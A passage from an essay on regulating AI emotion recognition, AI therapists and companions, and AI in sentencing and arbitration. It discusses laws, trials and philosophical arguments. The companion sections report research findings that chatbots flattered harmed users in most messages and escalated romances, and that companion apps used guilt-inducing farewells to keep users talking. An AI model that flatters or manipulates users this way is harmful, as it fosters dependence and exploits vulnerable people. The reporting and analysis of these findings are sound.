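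The Hungarian data protection authority had already ruled on a similar case in 2022, when it found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, by using AI to detect the emotions of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions when it analysed voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also fined the bank and wanted the employees' interests weighed separately because of their subordinate position. The AI Act's drafters later reasoned in much the same way, but the Hungarian decision also protected customers, whom Article 5(1)(f) leaves out. The authority reached its decision without explicitly classing the voice data as biometric, a classification that can bring in stricter rules under the GDPR.

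No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under Article 5(1)(f) itself by early December 2026, though an investigation can run for a long time before becoming public. Meanwhile, the idea has spread to California. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reports a statewide ban on mood-predicting technology and the collection of neural data.

### How weak the science is

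Recital 44, which explains the ban in the Act's preamble, expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. It cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) identified the same three shortcomings in a review of research on faces and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

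Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the face that is supposed to express it. Barrett and colleagues relied on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the face and the measured emotion averaged 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. In one field study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

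Few studies report false positives, so evidence is mostly missing on specificity, which concerns how often the face appears without the emotion. Suppose a camera checks an agent at 1,000 moments during the week, and she is angry at 40 of them. If she scowls a quarter of the time when angry, roughly the average Barrett gave in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), the camera records 10 angry scowls. If she also scowls at 5% of the other 960 moments, that adds 48. The camera detected every scowl correctly, but only 10 of the 58, about one in six, came from anger, and it missed the other 30 angry moments.

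On generalisability, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in small, remote societies. They did find studies of how people there interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, interpret a wide-eyed gasp as a threat, whereas Westerners interpret it as fear.

Faces do carry some information. According to the review, people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. Context seems to supply much of what a face leaves out. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately consistent expressions. Observers judged the same photographs differently once they knew the scenario. The research is therefore damaging for products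 that infer emotions from faces alone, but much less so for those that also use the conversation, the time of day and the last six months of calls.

Language models have made the second kind of product more plausible. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models did on five tests that psychologists had designed for people. One question asks what an employee is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the correct answer is relief. Others ask how best to calm oneself or help a colleague in tears. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies, and outscored them on all five tests.

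These tests use written stories, with an answer key drawn from experts or psychological theory. A high score shows that a model can identify what people typically feel in a situation that has already been described, not that it can detect what a particular agent feels on a particular call. The human samples were also largely students, so the results don't show how the models compare with the best people. Still, the models date from around the end of 2024, and the Commission reads the ban as not covering emotions inferred from text.

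Schlegel and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that automatic recognition of emotion from faces and voices now matches human accuracy, even on natural recordings, though they did not test this themselves. The meaning of "accuracy" depends on where the emotion labels came from. A system that agrees with human raters as well as they agree with one another can guess emotions as well as they do, but it may share all their errors. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) cites recent work on this problem. In one 2026 study, language models reproduced the emotion labels that people choose but not how uncertain people are about them. In another, on facial expressions, part of the models' uncertainty tracked disagreement among the human labellers and did not shrink as the training data grew.

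### Where the ban stops

The limits of the ban make more sense as a response to unequal power than to weak science. A model that misreads the voice of a bank's call-centre agent should misread the customer's about as often, yet the Act forbids only reading the agent's emotions. Weak science also makes the medical exception hard to explain, since a wrong reading can hurt a patient more than a clerk, although medical devices have to pass their own checks. A customer who dislikes the analysis can hang up and change banks, while the agent would have to change jobs. The European Commission says the ban is restricted to work and education to address an imbalance of power.

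Unequal power does not fully explain the ban's limits either. A detective has more power over a suspect than a manager has over a clerk, so a legislator concerned mainly with unequal power would hardly have left out police stations. Article 5(1)(f) does not cover lie detectors or emotion screening at large events, which the Commission mentions among the technology's possible uses. The advocacy group EPIC wants a ban in all contexts, which would remove the inconsistency.

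Lawyers disagree about whether the ban would still be justified if the science improved. According to *Teaching without emotions*, an article about the ban in schools, some commentators fault legislators for relying too heavily on the weak science, because the justification could disappear once engineers fix the flaws. The article argues that the primary reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, which would remain. That is the better reading, because the ban applies only at work and in school. Article 5(1)(f) contains no test of accuracy, so even a perfect product would be illegal unless the Act were amended. But its maker could cite Recital 44 when lobbying for an amendment and argue that the legislators' own concerns no longer applied.

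### If the readings were accurate

Suppose software could tell what a call-centre agent feels as well as his closest friend could. The agent is polite to an abusive caller but privately despises him. His employer is entitled to the politeness, which is part of the job, but it is hard to see why she would be entitled to know about the contempt. People ordinarily decide for themselves whom to tell about their feelings, and an accurate reading takes away this control, which is sometimes called affective privacy. An inaccurate reading takes away less because it reveals nothing true, though it may cause plenty of other trouble. The privacy objection is therefore one of principle, and it becomes stronger as the software becomes more accurate.

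Software can track an agent's emotions every minute, keep the results and rank him against two hundred colleagues. Perceptive managers also read their staff, and nobody proposes to ban that, but a manager notices only some moods and forgets most of them, and the agent can read her face in return. These are differences of scale, so the objection is not strictly to machines. Most people would also object if a firm hired a gifted psychologist to sit beside each agent and write down his feelings minute by minute. The law has never needed to forbid this because no firm could afford it. On this view, legislators are withholding from machines a power that employers should not have at all and could not afford to use without them.

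A related worry is that people who know they are being scored will start to police themselves. A call-centre agent can satisfy a crude system by smiling, but an accurate one would detect a false smile, so he would have to become cheerful or accept the mark against him. That is disturbing, but how far it would happen is an empirical question. The European Commission says only that continuous monitoring with wearable devices "may increase work-stress". Researchers could compare monitored and unmonitored call centres, just as McCarthy wanted Weizenbaum to test his fears about therapy. If the monitored agents were no more strained than the others, this worry would shrink, but the privacy objection would remain.

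Inoshita argues that better measurement cannot settle who should have the final say when the agent disagrees with the software. Inoshita defines the "meaning" of an emotional moment as the spread of labels that a population of annotators would give it. Adding annotators removes some of the uncertainty about that spread, but the rest remains because the moment really is ambiguous. With the few annotators that projects can afford, nobody can properly estimate this remaining uncertainty for a single moment, however confident the model's output looks. Inoshita then adds the explicit moral premise that a system should not have the authority to determine a quantity it cannot recover, and concludes that the final say belongs to the person having the emotion, who also knows more of the context.

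The statistical part supports the modest conclusion that a confident label may conceal real ambiguity. It gives weaker support for giving the agent the final say over what he feels. The spread of labels describes what observers would say about him, and their disagreement shows that they are unreliable but does not show that he is right. People misjudge their own feelings too. And because the argument depends on a limit to measurement, it does not cover a machine that reads emotions accurately. Inoshita allows the system limited authority where the ambiguity is negligible.

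An earlier proposal by Kim, which Inoshita discusses, does better here because it is openly ethical. It keeps the person as the final arbiter "even when predictive insight is strong". Giving people this authority doesn't require assuming that they are always right about themselves. If the chart shows "hostile" and the agent says he was frightened, his employer should have to consider his account or, better still, what he said to the customer. Otherwise he could lose his job over a state of mind that he denies and that no colleague witnessed. A rule against disciplining people for inferred feelings would prevent this even without a ban on inferring them. The ban goes further, so justifying it also requires the argument from privacy.

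### Assistive and clinical uses

Some uses of emotion recognition help people who would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The European Commission accepts systems that help autistic employees and students, or that make a workplace more accessible to people who are blind or deaf. A blind employee could learn from an earpiece that a colleague has started to frown. Doctors may use emotion recognition when they examine patients, and emergency services may analyse callers' voices.

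In the assistive case, software also reads the colleague's emotions at work, perhaps without her consent. This is tolerable if nobody keeps a record, because the reading does her little or no harm when it goes to a peer who wants to understand her and has no power over her, rather than to a manager who can dismiss her.

The accuracy objection applies fully to these uses, though. An autistic employee whose tool mistakes concentration for anger will apologise to people who were only thinking. Barrett and colleagues report that teaching autistic people to recognise standard facial expressions does not help them much in everyday life, and a device built on the same expressions could fail in the same way. Better science would strengthen the case for these uses, but it would make a supervisor's use of the technology more intrusive.

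The ban also disadvantages some of the people it protects. Under the Commission's interpretation, an employer may not offer software that detects depression from a worker's voice, even if it works and she wants it. Lobel made the same complaint about California's drivers, who cannot opt in to safety monitoring. The Commission's caution is understandable, because an employee may find it hard to refuse what her employer offers, and it is dangerous for an employer to hold a record of her depression. But that danger comes from the employer having the record, and her doctor could use the same software as a medical device without telling anyone at work.

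## Laws against AI therapists and limits on AI companions

An AI therapist is a program that treats anxiety, depression or similar troubles by talking with people. An AI companion plays a friend, relative or lover, and remembers its user from one conversation to the next. Illinois banned AI therapists in 2025, while California and China have limited AI companions. Lawmakers worried partly about bad advice, which better programs would fix. But many people also feel that comfort from a machine is the wrong thing to offer someone in distress, even when it helps.

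### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Its main rule bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines a licensed professional as an individual with a state licence, so a program cannot qualify even if it gets good results.

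Illinois therapists also may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not use AI to detect emotions or mental states at all, whereas the EU's ban on emotion recognition makes an exception for medical uses.

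AI may do only office work and some analysis. It may schedule appointments, handle bills, keep therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and organise referrals, and the therapist stays fully responsible for all of it. Before a therapist records or transcribes a session for this purpose, the client must receive a written explanation and explicitly agree, and accepting general terms of use does not count. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, and it sets the amount after a hearing, according to the harm done.

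Under the Act, a psychologist may use software to write up a session if the client consents. She may not give the client a program that talks him through breathing exercises during a panic attack between sessions, even if she has tested it herself and reads the whole exchange the next morning. He may still buy a workbook with the same exercises, because the Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It also exempts peer support and religious counselling.

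He may also ask a general-purpose chatbot for help, but it is unclear whether the Act covers this. The Act defines therapy as a service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and the chatbot's maker can reply that it doesn't provide the chatbot for those purposes. The ban therefore places the most restriction on developers who say openly that their program treats illness, who are also the most likely to test it on patients.

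The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers". The Act contains no procedure for showing that a program is competent, although this purpose sounds like an objection to inaccuracy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes another aim, "protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. Protecting jobs is an understandable aim for a legislature, but it is as much a reason to ban good programs as bad ones, and it may conflict with what patients need.

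### Limits on companions in California and China

California's legislature tried to follow Illinois with SB 903. One version of the bill took the Illinois Act's title, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, accepted AI as a therapist's tool but said in a statement from his office that "it cannot be the professional itself". LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, then a veto on 30 September 2026.

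California has a narrower law from 2025, AB 489. It forbids developers to state or imply that a licensed professional is providing an AI system's output, as Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains. A company cannot present its chatbot as a psychologist, but California has no ban like Illinois's on what the chatbot does.

For companions, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) relies mostly on disclosure. It covers programs that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must say that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also publish a protocol for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis line. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy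 Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it may be hard to tell which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

SB 243 also gave users known to be minors a few protections, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law, which is stricter, replaces these protections. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion and submit to independent audits, according to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026).

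*A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists outputs that operators must take reasonable measures to keep from children, including romantic roleplay, excessive flattery, and manipulation that fosters reliance on the chatbot and isolation from family and friends. Only a parent can change the default settings, which limit how long a child can use the chatbot and how much it remembers.

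China's Interim Measures came into force on 15 July 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that much would depend on whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is fairly narrow. It applies to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and excludes customer service, work assistants and education (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

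Within that scope, the Measures bar providers from designing a service to replace real social relationships, cater to users excessively or induce dependence. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. If a user seems likely to self-harm, the provider must contact their guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down.

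Adults in either place are still allowed to use AI companions, including romantic ones. Neither government reserves companionship for humans the way Illinois reserves therapy.

### What the trials found

The best evidence for AI therapy comes from a program that Illinois would not allow on the market. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers built to provide therapy. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list.

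After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more among users. They used the program for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

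A waiting list is easy to beat because people on one know they are getting no treatment. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the program replied inappropriately. So the trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a competent therapist, or that it would be safe without supervision. But a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who has no prospect of seeing a therapist.

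The evidence on companionship is more worrying and harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

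The amount of time people spent with the chatbot seemed to matter more. Those who used it longest each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group assigned to go without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

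*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chatbot conversations with people who had suffered bad outcomes. The chatbots were sycophantic (flattering or too quick to agree) in more than 70% of messages. They were also more likely to escalate a romance once the user had started one. Because the researchers selected people who had already come to harm, their figures describe bad cases but don't measure how common those cases are. Regulators need both kinds of data, but data on how common these cases are isn't available.

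### Simulated care as deception

One argument against machine care is that it is a lie. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feeling Machines* that a chatbot's empathy is pattern matching, and that people trust it because they project understanding onto humanlike behaviour. A program that says it is sorry to hear about a death feels no sorrow, and greater skill would only make the pretence more convincing.

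The natural remedy is to tell people what they are talking to, as California and China now require. A woman who knows that her companion is software and finds it soothing has not been fooled, any more than a reader who cries over a novel. Chavan and colleagues object, correctly, that even fully aware users can become deeply attached. ELIZA's users were an early example. Attachment is not in itself a mistake, but it becomes one when it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that the program would miss a user who stopped writing.

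A legislature could deal with that belief directly by forbidding programs to claim feelings. A program could still help someone with panic attacks notice that the disaster she keeps predicting doesn't happen. Human therapists presumably also act more interested than they are sometimes, at the end of a long day, and their patients don't usually call it fraud. Deception is therefore a good reason to control what a program says about itself, but a poor reason to allow only people to provide therapy.

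### Care without anyone who cares

Even if the program makes no claims, one could still object that care requires someone who can be affected by the person in need. Ifländer and colleagues describe the relationship as inherently lopsided, because the user brings real emotional needs to a system that has no stake in the relationship and cannot be hurt.

A man who has never told anyone that his uncle abused him as a boy may want advice when he finally tells someone, but he may also want somebody to believe him and to know it from then on. If he told a program, it could answer with more tact than any therapist in the state, but he would still not have told anyone. This is an objection in principle to AI therapists, and the difficulty of saying what a better program would add suggests that it does more than restate a common intuition.

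But mutual feeling matters less in therapy than in friendship or love. A therapist keeps her own troubles out of the room, charges by the hour and stops seeing the client when he is well. Much of what she does for insomnia or panic is technique, which people can also learn from the self-help books that Illinois exempts. The objection is therefore stronger against artificial friends and lovers than against artificial therapists, and within therapy it is stronger for the man with the secret than for someone who can't sleep. It also identifies something the machine fails to give, but doesn't show that what the machine does give is harmful.

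The strongest objection to banning AI therapists is that some people who use them would otherwise have no help, so they aren't giving up a person who would care about them. Reed Smith's *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill* notes that a substantial part of the state's population lives in areas with too few mental health providers, and that the shortage has pushed people towards AI. The Illinois Act doesn't increase the supply of therapists, so a patient there who would have used something like Therabot while waiting for one now waits without it.

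Allowing AI therapists could reduce access to human ones. Once an insurer or a health service can point to a cheap program, it has less reason to pay for people, and the poor may end up with software while the rich keep their therapists. The man with the secret would then have no human therapist to tell, even if he wanted one. This danger is real and would grow as the programs got better, but a legislature could guarantee access to a human therapist and let patients use the program as well.

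### Company without friction

Human friends forget birthdays, take offence and sometimes tell us we behaved badly. Ifländer and colleagues fear that people who get used to an AI companion without these faults will find human relationships harder to maintain. They add that some of the harm falls on partners and friends, who never agreed to it. Research they cite by Cheng and colleagues (2026) offers some support. People who had interacted with a sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts with others.

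However, engineers can reduce sycophancy, and some users have few human ties to lose. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. They measured relief over minutes and days, so the result does not rule out harm over years. Still, a widower who has outlived his friends can benefit from an hour of relief each evening without giving up time with them.

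If an AI companion were as good as the best human friend, the objection that it draws people away from one another could become stronger or weaker, depending on what "good" means. If it means pleasant and always available, a better companion will draw people further apart. But a really good friend notices that you haven't called your sister for a month and tells you to do it, and a companion that did this as well as the best human friend would answer much of the objection. It is unclear whether anyone will sell such a companion, because a company that earns money from conversation loses some whenever its product sends a customer away.

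### Who controls the companion

Some companion apps already use manipulation to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for going. In their experiments, such messages led people to engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye.

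A firm also decides whether a companion stays the way its user knows it. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed or changed features such as erotic roleplay, users reported grief and a sense of betrayal, according to Chavan and colleagues. Unlike a friend who ends a friendship, a company can do this to all its users at once for business reasons. Ifländer and colleagues warn that companies may exploit loneliness commercially, and cite a European survey in which 35% of respondents said they felt lonely at least some of the time.

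This objection would still apply however much the technology improved, because a companion that understands its user better gives its owner more influence over him. But it is an objection to the owner. Human therapists also earn more when patients keep coming, and societies handle this with professional duties and licences rather than by banning paid therapy. China requires providers to let users leave promptly, which addresses companions' attempts to keep users from saying goodbye, and Adam's Law makes operators responsible for some kinds of manipulation of children. A public health service could also run a companion, and it would have no interest in prolonging the conversation.

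Regulation can move the power to shape people's feelings from companies to the government without reducing it. Alongside their rules against dependence, the Chinese Measures forbid companions to generate content that violates socialist core values or undermines national unity. A lonely person may tell a companion things he tells nobody else, and in China the company that receives them must also enforce the government's limits on how the companion may reply. Someone worried about private firms shaping people's feelings has reason to worry about this arrangement too.

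### Suleyman's proposal not to build seemingly conscious AI

All these rules govern companions that companies have already decided to make. In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, proposed that companies should not build "seemingly conscious AI" at all. He meant a system that gives a convincing impression of having experiences, whether or not it has any. The ingredients he listed include fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims to subjective experience, a sense of self and the ability to set its own goals. He thought developers could combine them within two or three years.

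Suleyman saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious. He feared that many people would believe they were, become attached to them, and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which would distract from the welfare of humans and animals. He therefore wanted companies to stop encouraging the belief and to design systems that present themselves only as AI. Companies might even build in moments that break the illusion.

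The proposal goes further against deception than a disclosure rule, because it would change the misleading behaviour instead of attaching a warning to it. The case for it does not depend on machines performing badly, since a more capable imitation would worry Suleyman more. However, the line is hard to draw. Memory and a warm manner are useful in a tutor or a medical assistant, and people credited ELIZA with understanding when it had almost nothing on Suleyman's list. A ban on outright claims to feel pain or love would be much easier to follow than a ban on seeming conscious.

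A deeper objection is that Suleyman might be wrong about some future system. If developers train every sign of experience out of their models, a conscious one would look like the rest. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose instead that an AI should prompt emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status. By that standard, a design is at fault if it makes people care too much about a mere tool or too little about something that can suffer.

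Suleyman has a partial answer. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model's statement that it is sad is little evidence that it is. Removing such statements therefore loses less information than it seems to. But nobody can settle whether a model feels anything, so training it to deny having feelings replaces an uncertain statement with a confident one. It would be more honest to have the model say that its words are poor evidence either way. If an AI companion did turn out to have feelings, the objection that nobody is there would fail, and its owner would have to justify renting it out.

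Therabot's users felt a bond with it, and in human therapy a good bond tends to go with a good result. If some of the benefit comes from the program seeming to care, periodically breaking that illusion could also make the treatment worse for patients. Researchers could test whether seeming to care helps by giving one group of patients a warm program and another group a plain one that teaches the same exercises.

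## AI in sentencing and arbitration

In several American states, judges see a computer's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend before sentencing. Since November 2025, firms in a construction dispute have also been able to let software draft the binding decision of their arbitrator, a private judge. A person signs the final decision in both settings, but defendants have no choice about the forecast, while the arbitration software is used only if both firms agree. Most people would probably find the arbitration software easier to accept, even though it drafts the decision and the forecast only informs one.

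### Eric Loomis's risk scores

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial court then ordered a report on his background. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that the report included an assessment by COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections officials plan treatment and supervision.

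COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and his answers, one of which was that he had 12 previous arrests. The program compares this information with data on other offenders and produces three scores from one to ten, shown as bars on a chart, for the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending at all, and of reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. Northpointe keeps the weighting of the answers secret, so neither he nor the judge could see how much his arrests or any other answer affected his scores.

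The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Yet the background report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

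Loomis appealed on three grounds: that he could not check a secret formula, that his COMPAS scores were based on the behaviour of a group, and that they took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three. On the first, it reasoned that he could check the 21 answers and argue that the scores were wrong. This only partly answers his objection, because a man who agrees that he has 12 arrests still can't tell whether the program gives them too much weight. On the second, the court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, but thought a judge who knew this could still use the scores alongside other information.

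Of Loomis's three arguments, the one about sex is the most interesting for the test of the perfectly accurate machine, because better data would not answer it. Men reoffend more often than women, and the court concluded that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. Its whole justification for using sex was accuracy. Loomis argued that a generalisation about men can be true and still be an unlawful reason to treat a particular man worse. He therefore objected in principle, although the parties also disagreed about how COMPAS actually used sex.

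### What the court allowed

Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS risk scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. A judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.

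These rules are hard to follow together. For a defendant like Loomis, the alternative to supervision in the community is prison, so a judge who consults the score about supervision has also consulted it about prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Weighing a fact differs from depending on it, but only the judge can tell which he did, and he may be mistaken. Horne later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this, but Horne had never considered the case without having seen the scores.

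Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She also complained that her colleagues did not understand the tool and had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though the court "needed all the help it could get."

Most of the required warnings concern accuracy, and the court expected to revise them as research improved. Its limit on using forecasts to set sentence length depends less on accuracy, because sentences are also meant to deter, rehabilitate and punish. As with parole, even a perfect forecast cannot determine what someone deserves.

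### The arbitrator's drafting software

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of private dispute resolution, offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA trained the system on past construction awards and had experts refine it.

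The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which each side submits its claims, evidence and legal authorities, and software summarises them for the parties to correct. The software then writes an account of the case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the parties may comment on that too. After that, only the human arbitrator sees the software's work. She edits its summaries of the issues, gives feedback on its analysis of each one, and receives a draft award, which she can revise before issuing it.

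A roofer who blames the weather for finishing late can therefore correct the software if it gets the storm dates wrong, but he never sees its analysis of whether the storms excuse the delay. So he cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the software's reasoning or signed it unchanged. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't see the arbitrator's drafts either, but she writes those drafts herself. The American Arbitration Association says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the arbitrator is responsible for catching any errors and that the award is always hers.

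COMPAS gave Judge Horne three numbers bearing on one part of his decision, whereas this software proposes the entire decision, with reasons. But there is much less evidence of how well it works. The AAA advertises savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, but these figures come from testing before the launch. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a more optimistic estimate from the AAA, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

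By March 2026, the AAA's AI Arbitrator had not issued an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers enthusiastic about the technology but reluctant to go first. A party that expects to lose also has little reason to agree to a faster decision. The AAA now offers a simulator that uses one side's papers to estimate how an arbitrator might rule. Its estimates are not binding, but they could save more money than the AI Arbitrator would if they lead a firm with a weak case to settle.

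### Forecasts and verdicts

The studies of COMPAS available to the Wisconsin court disagreed. A New York study put its accuracy at 71%, while a 2007 review for California's prison system found little evidence that it predicted reoffending. A later Californian study found its forecasts of general reoffending acceptable, but not its forecasts of violence. In another study, cited by Justice Abrahamson, four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS using only age and the number of previous convictions. They also found that untrained people recruited online did about as well from short descriptions of defendants. All three methods were right about two-thirds of the time, so Northpointe's secret formula apparently added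 little to the information a judge already had in the file.

ProPublica's analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed this, and much of the argument was about what makes a score fair. Suppose a program rates two groups of 100 people, and in each group 60% of those it labels high-risk are later arrested, against 20% of those it labels low-risk. In the first group, it labels 50 people high-risk, including 20 of the 60 who are never arrested. In the second, it labels 20 people high-risk, including 8 of the 72 who are never arrested. The label predicts equally well in both groups, but someone who will never be arrested is three times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first. A perfect forecast would remove this unfairness because it would make no errors, but it would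 still reproduce any bias in whom the police arrest.

Forecasting did better on bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that using an algorithm's predictions could have cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by about two-fifths without raising crime. Like Laqueur and Copus on parole, they had to estimate what detained people would have done if released. Bail also suits an algorithm better than sentencing does because it depends much more on predicting what the defendant will do.

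*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. That experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges followed sympathy and ignored precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but failed. Their 2026 sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on which state's law should govern a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges had done so about half the time.

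Whether these results favour the machine depends on the task. A driver's likeability shouldn't affect which state's law applies, and the model was better on that question. But Wisconsin judges must consider an offender's character when sentencing, so ignoring everything sympathetic about a defendant would be a legal mistake. There is also no correct answer to check a sentence against, as there is for the choice of law. Neither experiment involved a live hearing, but the models have improved so quickly that it would be unwise to rest the case for human judges on their being better at legal reasoning.

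### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a machine would wrong defendants even if it gave each of them the sentence the best judge would have given. She starts from recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply as persons. People don't have to earn it, as they do esteem, so a court owes it even to someone whose conduct it rightly condemns.

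Judges also have duties to the people in front of them. Susienka argues that to respect a defendant, a judge must decide that this person should serve the sentence, aware of what it will mean for his life, and accept the decision as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that a machine cannot do it because it is not conscious of itself and does not share the vulnerability that lets one person feel compassion for another. A judge who merely reads out the machine's answer doesn't do it either. The defendant then has grounds for complaint, even if every expert agrees that the sentence is correct, because nobody has borne its moral weight.

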